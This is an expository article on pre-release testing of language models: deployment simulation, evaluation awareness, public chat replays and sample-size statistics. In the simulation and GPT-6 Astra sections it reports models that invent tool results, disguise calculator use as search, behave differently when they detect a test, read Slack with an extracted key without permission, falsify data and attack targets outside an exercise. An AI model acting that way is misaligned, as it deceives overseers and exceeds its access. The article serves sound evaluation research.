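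Asking the same questions and changing only the form of the answer isolates the effect of the answer format. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, did this with *pruned* models, which have some of their weights set to zero. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it each question in two ways, once by letting it write an answer and once by scoring four options. Of the Swahili questions that the original model had answered correctly both ways, the pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 39%, compared with 12% in English. Across all languages, written answers lost 21% of the accuracy they could have lost, compared with 5% for multiple choice.

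When the pruned model answered wrongly, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the possible next tokens, so a model that always picks the top token would miss it. Some of the measured loss may come from strict marking. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues counted the second answer as wrong, although it is only less precise.

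The gap between the original and pruned models also depended on the prompt. In Swahili, adding one example question with its answer cut it from 23.5 to 5.5 points. Benchmarks often include such examples (Marchisio's multiple-choice test had five), so they can hide a loss that users would notice when they ask a question without examples.

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 35 compressed versions of six models on ten benchmarks. Quantization did less damage than pruning, and broad academic knowledge survived better than knowledge of particular characters and people. Compressed models also kept more of their ability to follow single instructions than to satisfy every instruction in a prompt. Ning and colleagues attribute this to weaker coordination, but multiplying the probabilities of following each instruction also predicts it. Suppose compression lowers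 the chance of following any one instruction from 90% to 85.5%, a relative loss of 5%. If the instructions are independent, the chance of following all three in a prompt falls from 73% to 62.5%, a relative loss of 14%. Users who ask for several things at once will therefore notice more damage than single-instruction scores suggest.

A tester can separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scoring method by sampling both benchmark prompts and users' prompts, and scoring all the replies with the same side-by-side comparison. A difference between the two samples' results then comes from the prompts. Also scoring the benchmark replies with the benchmark's own rule shows what that rule misses.

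### From symptom to gap

Before looking for a cause, testers should split complaints by date, software version, language and session length, because several faults may be present at once. For each symptom, the table lists the most likely gap and a first check. Some faults will have other causes. For example, a model may behave better in tests because it detects that it is being tested.

| Symptom | Probable gap in the tests | First check |
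|---|---|---|
| New sessions work, but long or resumed ones get worse | Every test starts fresh and ends quickly | Resume saved sessions with the clock moved forward |
| Users see the fault and staff don't | Staff use another build or other settings | Install the public build and switch off internal experiments |
| The same prompt sometimes works and sometimes fails | Tests use one batch size or type of chip | Repeat the prompt on production servers, and unit-test the token selection |
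| A few users get many bad replies and most get none | Tests bypass the production router | Compare failure rates by server |
| Multiple-choice scores hold, but written answers get worse | The scoring supplies the answer | Ask the same questions without options or examples |
| The model fails on short, vague requests | Test prompts contain too much information | Remove the desired behaviour and background from the prompts |
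| The model follows single instructions but not several together | Tests score each instruction separately | Count the replies that satisfy every instruction |
| Complaints come mainly from one language or dialect | An average hides the group, or the prompts are translations | Test each group separately on messages its members wrote |
| A simulated customer succeeds where people fail | The simulator is too cooperative | Have people repeat a sample of the tasks |
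| Approval rises, but expert testers are uneasy | The measure of success rewards the fault | Write a test for the behaviour that worries them |
| Tests found a small loss, and users find it unacceptable | None; the margin was too wide | Ask users what they would trade before setting a new margin |

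## Replaying real conversations through a new model

Before releasing a new model, a developer can have it respond to conversations that users had with the old one. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. The inputs are natural, so the developer doesn't have to guess what users will ask, and it can check the resulting forecast of the new model's behavior after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI used the method to predict how often its models would misbehave.

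### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose users are talking to GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave in its place. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each message and everything before it, which together form the *prefix*, and delete everything after it.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
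3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix a way of measuring each one. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to GPT-5.4's real replies and compare the rates.

For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 for a recipe and then asked it to halve the quantities. GPT-5.4 would receive both requests and GPT-5.2's recipe and write only the halved version.

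Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded every reply. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes, and reconstructed forecasts for the earlier releases afterwards.

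### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Both the simulation and OpenAI's existing tests covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model. The existing tests use prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave in real conversations, so their inputs are also natural, but selected for difficulty. Of the 27 rates, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13 (92%), and the existing tests did so for 7 (54%).

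Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. None of those prompts drew an extremist reply from any of the models, so they could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times out of 10, but ten cases are too few to tell which method is better. On the 14 rates that changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about as often as expected by chance.

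The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
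|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer could also simply assume that every rate will stay the same. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, but overall it did not. They scored each forecast p against the K cases that they found in N real replies:

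−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

A lower score is better, and a forecast scores badly if it gave the observed count a very low probability. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, mostly because of the last two behaviours in the table. Without those two, the simulation would have had the better average, but this depends on its good score for tool results. If that behaviour is left out as well, the two methods have nearly the same average.

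The simulation predicted the rate more accurately than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, assuming no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because their rates changed, and a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change.

The 92% also makes the comparison with difficult prompts look more certain than it is. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not beat the rate estimates from difficult prompts by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.13). After the release, but before seeing the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, which were significantly better than those estimates (p = 0.006). They later corrected an error that had weakened the estimates from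 difficult prompts, and p rose to 0.047. They describe the whole sequence and do not treat the final result as confirmation.

### The largest miss

In *calculator hacking*, a model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulated release of that model, and the search found the behaviour, so the method could have warned OpenAI in advance. This is only one test, since they knew of no other new kind of misbehaviour in the period, and it was a fairly easy one, since OpenAI reports that calculator hacking was also the most common misbehaviour in GPT-5.1.

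For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The prediction implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

An error like this can come from the prefixes, because people may have talked about different things with GPT-5.2 than they later did with GPT-5.4. It can also come from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model, if the simulation doesn't reproduce them faithfully. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its simulated rate on its own prefixes, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

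r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the full error. Only the prefixes differ within the first bracket, so it measures the error from using old prefixes. Within the second, the model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. The two errors can cancel. For example, if old prefixes double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

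Old prefixes alone never caused an error larger than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this.

Before forecasting, a developer can look for such errors by running the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 replies, compared with 56.0 in real use.

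The safest way to test an equivalence claim is to compare two simulated rates, with the reference and the candidate answering the same prefixes in the same environment. If the environment lowers both rates by the same factor, their ratio doesn't change. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but they correctly indicated an increase. The comparison can still fail if the environment affects one model more than the other, for example because only one misuses a tool that the simulation reproduces badly.

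### Simulating the tools

Conversations in which the model uses tools are the hardest to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs or contact servers. Many of those files and servers will have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

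OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. The simulator can read the original conversation, so if the candidate makes the same call as the old model, the candidate gets the same result. The simulator can also run commands in a copy of the user's code from that time and use a database of earlier tool calls and their results. For network requests, it has read-only access to some services.

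Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model saw the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the difference. This result depends on one judge, and a better one might still tell the endings apart. But when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works.

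### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is being tested. It matters for an equivalence claim because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model takes a share a of its inputs for tests, misbehaves at rate t on those and at rate u on the rest. Its overall rate is

a × t + (1 − a) × u

Suppose the reference model misbehaves on 2% of inputs, whether or not it classifies them as tests. The candidate misbehaves on 2% of the inputs it classifies as tests and 10% of the rest. If it classifies 99% of the test prompts as tests, its measured rate is 2.08%, which is within an equivalence margin of one percentage point. If it classifies only 5% of real conversations as tests, its rate in use is 9.6%. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would only make the 2.08% estimate more precise.

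Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work, in fresh sessions, and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests included mathematics questions, programming tasks and scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. The model's reasoning suggests it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

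OpenAI reports that the figure for simulated conversations was 5.1%. The method's clearest advantage over traditional tests is that its prefixes come from real conversations.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working. Williams and colleagues therefore also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In tests of dishonesty and cheating, the model explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *Metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work, occurred in 62% to 76% of cases in those tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones.

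These monitors can find only what a model writes down. Other researchers have looked for evidence inside the model with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues applied a probe to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). The probe classed between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four sets of deception tests as test-like.

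*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probes of six open models with the models' written answers, looking for signs that the models could tell tests from real use. The models were shown real messages from WildChat and questions from an honesty benchmark. In the best layer of each model, a probe ranked a random real message as more like real use than a random test question more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet only 0.17% to 6.1% of the models' answers to the benchmark showed any sign of awareness of being tested, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted which answers those were. A model that never mentions being tested may still register the difference. The study doesn't show that this difference changes how honestly the models answer, although artificially strengthening the signal made some of them mention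 tests more often.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's flagged continuations, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. It extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

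A gap this large would be very unlikely if both models were equally prone to such behaviour. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. This awareness might partly explain why Astra behaved better.

Stated suspicions alone probably don't explain the gap. The 9.6% comes to about 5,200 tasks. To account for the whole difference, Astra would have had to hold back from serious misbehaviour in 39 of them, or 0.75%, which is more than five times Sol's overall rate. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check can't exclude tasks in which Astra had suspicions it didn't state, and the same system card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does.

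The evidence on realism is mixed. A judge mistook Astra's simulated continuations for the real ones 42.6% of the time, which is fairly close to 50%, and metagaming was about as common in the simulation as in real use. OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative than the rise from 0.76%, because the original work came from other models. Astra may mention tests more often than those models did, even in real use. Measuring how often Astra mentions tests in its own real tasks would help settle this.

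Two outside groups also tested Astra in their own scenarios. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high effort setting, and 50.6% at the highest, included a statement by Astra that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

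The UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite problem. In simulated hacking exercises that didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the tests exaggerate the danger. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in use.

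Tool errors and unexpected file changes during ordinary work can make a model suspicious in both real and simulated traffic, according to one reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Leaving these out would make a simulation less realistic, so a tester should keep them and compare how often they occur in each kind of traffic.

### WildChat as a public substitute

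Outside researchers don't have access to a developer's private conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a dataset whose contributors agreed to publication. In OpenAI's test of this approach, Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real ChatGPT use. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

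Individual errors can be much larger than the average error. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat to forecast problem rates for five OpenAI models, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. With a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. WildChat can show roughly which problems are common and which are rare, but it can't support a claim that requires a narrow margin of error.

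The errors were much larger for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains little tool use and few longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one.

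Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of dishonesty and similar behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic safety tests, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll point out that it could equally mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as invented facts. Nobody compared the results for these companies' models with real rates of misbehaviour.

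### What a replay leaves out

The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, programs that call the model directly, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A company that mainly uses ChatGPT to analyse documents would learn little from these rates.

A replay also tests only one reply at a time. Each prefix contains the old model's earlier replies, so the candidate never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts measured only single replies, so they can't show whether a model gradually leads a user astray over 20 messages. This limitation is more serious for long tasks. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents,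 and now advises that tests match real tasks in length as well as mix. A replay that builds each prefix directly from stored conversations will also miss bugs in the surrounding software like the one that made Claude Code delete its earlier reasoning.

Users also change what they ask for. If a new model is better at programming, people will give it harder programming tasks, and old conversations contain few of those. The finding that old prefixes cause only a small error comes from one change between similar models, so it may not hold for a model with a new tool or much greater ability. For many behaviours, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more within a model's period of use than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. They now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

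The same grader produces both the forecast and the real rate. If it misses half of all invented facts, both figures will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. If the two match, the simulation predicts what the grader will flag, but a developer still needs people to check a sample of replies to find out what the grader misses.

A replay can't reliably find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, unless the tester deliberately samples riskier conversations. Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more than one example. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new misbehaviour, they assumed that their search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, finding nothing new rules out,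 with 95% confidence, any new kind of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. They support the assumption by pointing out that the search found calculator hacking, but outsiders can't test the assumption on the same data without OpenAI's private records.

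## Choosing the sources and number of test inputs

Replayed conversations don't cover every kind of input, so a thorough test combines inputs from several sources. The tester has to decide what each source is for and how many inputs to take from it.

### What each source can show

| Source | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logged traffic | Estimating how often failures occur in current use | Leaves out users who opt out and anything the logs don't store |
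| Public collections, such as WildChat | Rough checks that outsiders can run and repeat | Often old, and models may have trained on them |
| Volunteers' data | Kinds of use that are missing from the logs | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Hand-written cases | Known failures and firm requirements | Few in number, and limited to what the author thought of |
| Generated cases | Extreme values and rare combinations, in large numbers | Their failure rate doesn't carry over to real use |
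| Real inputs altered by a generator | Unusual combinations of realistic material | The alterations change how common each feature is |
| Gradual release to a few users | The whole product, including how users react | Failures reach real people |

Hand-written suites take the least compute to run. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. In one experiment, Commey added general-purpose rules to the prompt of a small Qwen model that had to answer from supplied documents and cite them, and the number of passes fell from 26 to 9 out of 30. Thirty cases are plenty to reveal a drop this large, but Commey did not intend them to estimate the model's reliability in production.

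Logged traffic raises problems of privacy and consent. Conversations contain names, medical details and trade secrets, and removing these changes the input. Replacing "Zoë" with "Anna", for example, would hide a fault in handling the letter ë. A developer can instead replay the original conversations inside the system that already stores them and let staff see only the totals, but this makes failures harder to diagnose. Users who refuse consent may use the product differently from those who agree. For example, if law firms opt out, the logs will contain fewer long contracts.

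Logs go out of date as users and products change, so recent ones are usually better. Complaints are biased towards failures that people notice. Suppose 1 in 100 users who receive broken code report it, but only 1 in 10,000 who receive a subtly wrong figure report that. If both failures are equally common, the developer will get 100 times as many reports of broken code. Complaints are therefore useful for finding faults, but they are a poor guide to how often those faults occur.

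The developer may also have trained the candidate on the test inputs. A developer that trains on its users' conversations and then replays them as tests will probably overestimate how well the model does on new conversations. The safest inputs are conversations that took place after the developer finished collecting the training data. Public collections are harder to keep out of training data, because any developer can use them.

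### The operational profile

An *operational profile* is a list of the tasks that a system performs, with the probability of each. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a systematic way to draw one up and use it to decide where to focus development effort. Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, illustrates the method with a telephone service that forwards calls. The testers had 500 test cases and allocated 85 of them, or 17%, to processing a fax. Within each task, they chose among different kinds of input, such as local and long-distance numbers, with equal probability.

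The probabilities can come from the previous version, a similar product or the business case for a new one. Musa thinks even a rough profile is much better than none. AT&T applied his wider method, which includes the profile, to two releases of an office telephone exchange. Customers reported a tenth as many problems, and system testing took half as long. Musa doesn't separate the effect of the profile from that of the other changes. He also helped create the method and taught courses on it.

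Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, collect objections to tests that follow normal use. A new product has no record of use, use changes over time, and different customers use the same product differently. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) gives an example from industry, in which a system's reliability in a user trial differed from the prediction because, according to the researchers, the expected usage profile differed from the real one. Chen and colleagues also cite the argument that software should cope with rare events, which such tests seldom include.

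### Random testing against partition testing

In *partition testing*, the tester divides the inputs into classes and takes a chosen number from each. *Random testing* draws from all the inputs without regard to class. According to Chen and colleagues, a 1979 textbook called random testing "probably the poorest" method, but a 1978 book had recommended it for a program's final test.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared the two methods by their chance of finding at least one failure. If the program fails on a share θ of all inputs, the chance for n random tests is

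1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If class i has a failure rate of θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, the chance that partition testing finds at least one failure is 1 minus the product of (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ over the classes. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes and their failure rates in a simulation model from earlier research. Partition testing did better, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests.

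The difference can be much larger when the tester knows where failures are likely. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to class A and 10% to class B, the program fails on 3% of all inputs, and the tester can run only ten tests. The table gives the chance of finding a failure.

| Location of the failures | 10 random tests | 9 from A, 1 from B | 5 from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in B | 26% | 30% | 83% |
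| All in A | 26% | 26% | 16% |

Taking five from each class works very well if the failures are in B and badly if they are in A. Partition testing is therefore better than random testing when the tester can guess which small classes are likely to fail. Hamlet and Taylor suggest concentrating on code that has failed before, code that changed late in the project, and code by the least experienced programmer. A tester without such clues can sample each class in proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues report a proof that proportional sampling is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are, if the classes don't overlap and the tester draws independently and uniformly within each one.

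The time each test takes can reverse the result. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) studies an ideal partition method that never tests the same class twice. This method is slower than random testing at establishing that a program works on 90% of its inputs if each partition test takes more than about four times as long as a random test.

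Finding failures also differs from showing that they are rare. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that if about 4.6 million tests drawn from real use all pass, we can be 99% confident that the program fails less than once in a million. One passing test in each of 100 input classes only bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 25, no matter how well the tester chose the classes.

### How many natural inputs

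By the rule of three, bounding a failure rate at 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 natural inputs without a failure. The candidate has to be much better than that to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 1 in 200,000, it has only a 22% chance of passing, and even at 1 in a million the chance is just 74%. A tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, which raises the number of inputs to about 474,000. A candidate that fails once in a million inputs would then pass 92% of the time.

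Comparing two models takes a different calculation. Suppose the reference fails at a rate p₁ of 10 per 100,000, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a candidate whose rate p₂ is twice as high. For rare failures, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 235,000

inputs per model. On average, the reference will fail on about 24 of these inputs and the candidate on 47.

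An equivalence claim also needs a margin. For example, it might state that the candidate's rate exceeds the reference's by less than 10 per 100,000. With 235,000 inputs per model, a candidate that is exactly as good as the reference has about a 96% chance of passing a one-sided test at that margin.

If both models answer the same inputs, the number can be smaller. It is smallest when the candidate fails on every input the reference fails on, plus an equal number of others. About 78,000 inputs are then enough to detect that the failure rate has doubled. If the two models fail on unrelated inputs, giving them the same inputs does not reduce the number needed.

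All these figures assume the inputs are independent. If 300,000 messages come from 3,000 users, and a fault affects either everything a user sends or nothing, a clean run counts as only 3,000 tests. Drawing one message per user avoids this problem but gives light users as much influence as heavy ones. The tester can correct for this by weighting each message by how many messages its user sent.

The figures also assume a perfect grader. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the true rate that a clean run leaves plausible. False alarms are a problem even when they are rare. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 good replies. The measured rates become about 60 and 70 per 100,000 instead of 10 and 20. The difference is still 10, but there is more random variation around it, and the required number of inputs rises to

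(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.0006 + 0.0007) / 0.0001² ≈ 1,020,000

per model. It is usually cheaper to have people check every flagged reply. With 235,000 replies from each model, they would have about 305 to read, and if they judge them correctly, the original sample size is enough again.

### Oversampling risky inputs

If a rare failure is concentrated in a small class of inputs, the tester can sample that class more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards. This is called *stratified sampling*, and each class is a *stratum*. Let wᵢ be the share of real use that falls in stratum i, and let fᵢ be the number of failures found in nᵢ test inputs from that stratum. The estimated failure rate in real use is the sum of wᵢ × fᵢ/nᵢ over all strata.

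Suppose 1% of an assistant's conversations involve deleting files. The tester replays 50,000 of these and 50,000 others, and finds 20 failures among the deletions and none elsewhere. The estimate is

0.01 × 20/50,000 + 0.99 × 0/50,000 = 4 per million

Without the weights, the tester would report 200 per million. A simple random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only about 1,000 deletions and have a 67% chance of showing no failures.

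The extra precision comes with a looser bound on the other conversations. Finding no failures in 50,000 of them bounds their failure rate at 60 per million, whereas finding none in a random sample of 100,000 would have bounded the rate for all conversations at 30 per million. Stratifying is therefore better suited to measuring a failure that the tester already suspects than to ruling out failures that nobody has thought of.

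The method fails if the tester leaves out a stratum. Suppose conversations with attached files make up 5% of use, but the sample contains none because the logs don't store attachments. If 1 in 1,000 of those conversations fails, they add 50 failures per million, and the true rate is 54 per million instead of 4. Reweighting can't correct this because there are no results from those conversations to weight.

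### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates too low for any practical amount of testing to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli made this argument about software such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Such software was commonly required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

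Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the way a program improved as developers fixed its bugs. In the experiment they used, removing the first six bugs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. Extending the trend, they calculated that the developers would need to remove 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend continued that far.

Systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that testers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard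 IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now makes very long test runs feasible. But they point out that other doubts then matter more. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test oracle overlooks a whole class of failures, running another billion tests with the same oracle won't reduce that chance. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

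Developers can test a language model on millions of prompts in parallel, which avoids Butler and Finelli's million-year wait. But showing that the model fails less than once in a billion inputs would still take 3 billion independent natural inputs and a grader that misses no failures. Developers who need a failure rate that low have to get it from something other than the model's tested behaviour, such as a separate program that blocks the dangerous action.

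### Gradual release

In a gradual release, a small share of users get the candidate and the rest stay on the reference. Commey points out that monitoring in production can catch new kinds of failure and changes in use that no one anticipated when preparing the tests. It also covers faults in the surrounding software and in long conversations, which a replay can miss.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and gives the candidate to 1% of its users. Collecting 235,000 conversations takes about 24 days. If the failure rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, about 47 of these conversations will fail, roughly 24 more than if the users had stayed on the reference. The extra failures may be acceptable if they are badly formatted tables, but not if they are deleted databases. A developer should therefore test for the most harmful failures before any release.

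The developer should choose the users at random, because people who sign up for early access may be more expert or more forgiving. It should also compare both groups over the same days and decide in advance when to check the results. Someone who tests at the 5% level every day for 24 days has much more than a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Users' approval isn't enough as a measure of success, as OpenAI learned from its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

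### Choosing tests after a change

In ordinary software, developers can record which code each test runs and skip the tests that don't run the changed code. This doesn't work for a new language model, because the change affects the calculation behind every reply.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tried another way to save time. They divided 500 programming tasks into 52 to 60 groups of similar tasks and ran a few from each group after a change to the model or prompt. They used these results and any changes in how the agent approached the tasks to decide which groups to test first. This detected groups with a drop in performance sooner than testing in random order did.

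Overall success rose after three of the four changes Muse and colleagues studied, but 7 to 13 groups of tasks got worse each time. For example, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 raised the success rate from 71.4% to 76.8%, but 7 of the 52 groups got worse. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because each group had at most 20 tasks and any increase in failures counted as a loss.

Predicting which individual answers will get worse is harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's, across six updates of small open models. No signal worked best for every task and update. Among questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, that the old model had answered correctly, low confidence ranked a newly wrong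 answer as riskier than one that was still correct 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But developers often don't know which questions the old model answered correctly, and across all questions the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

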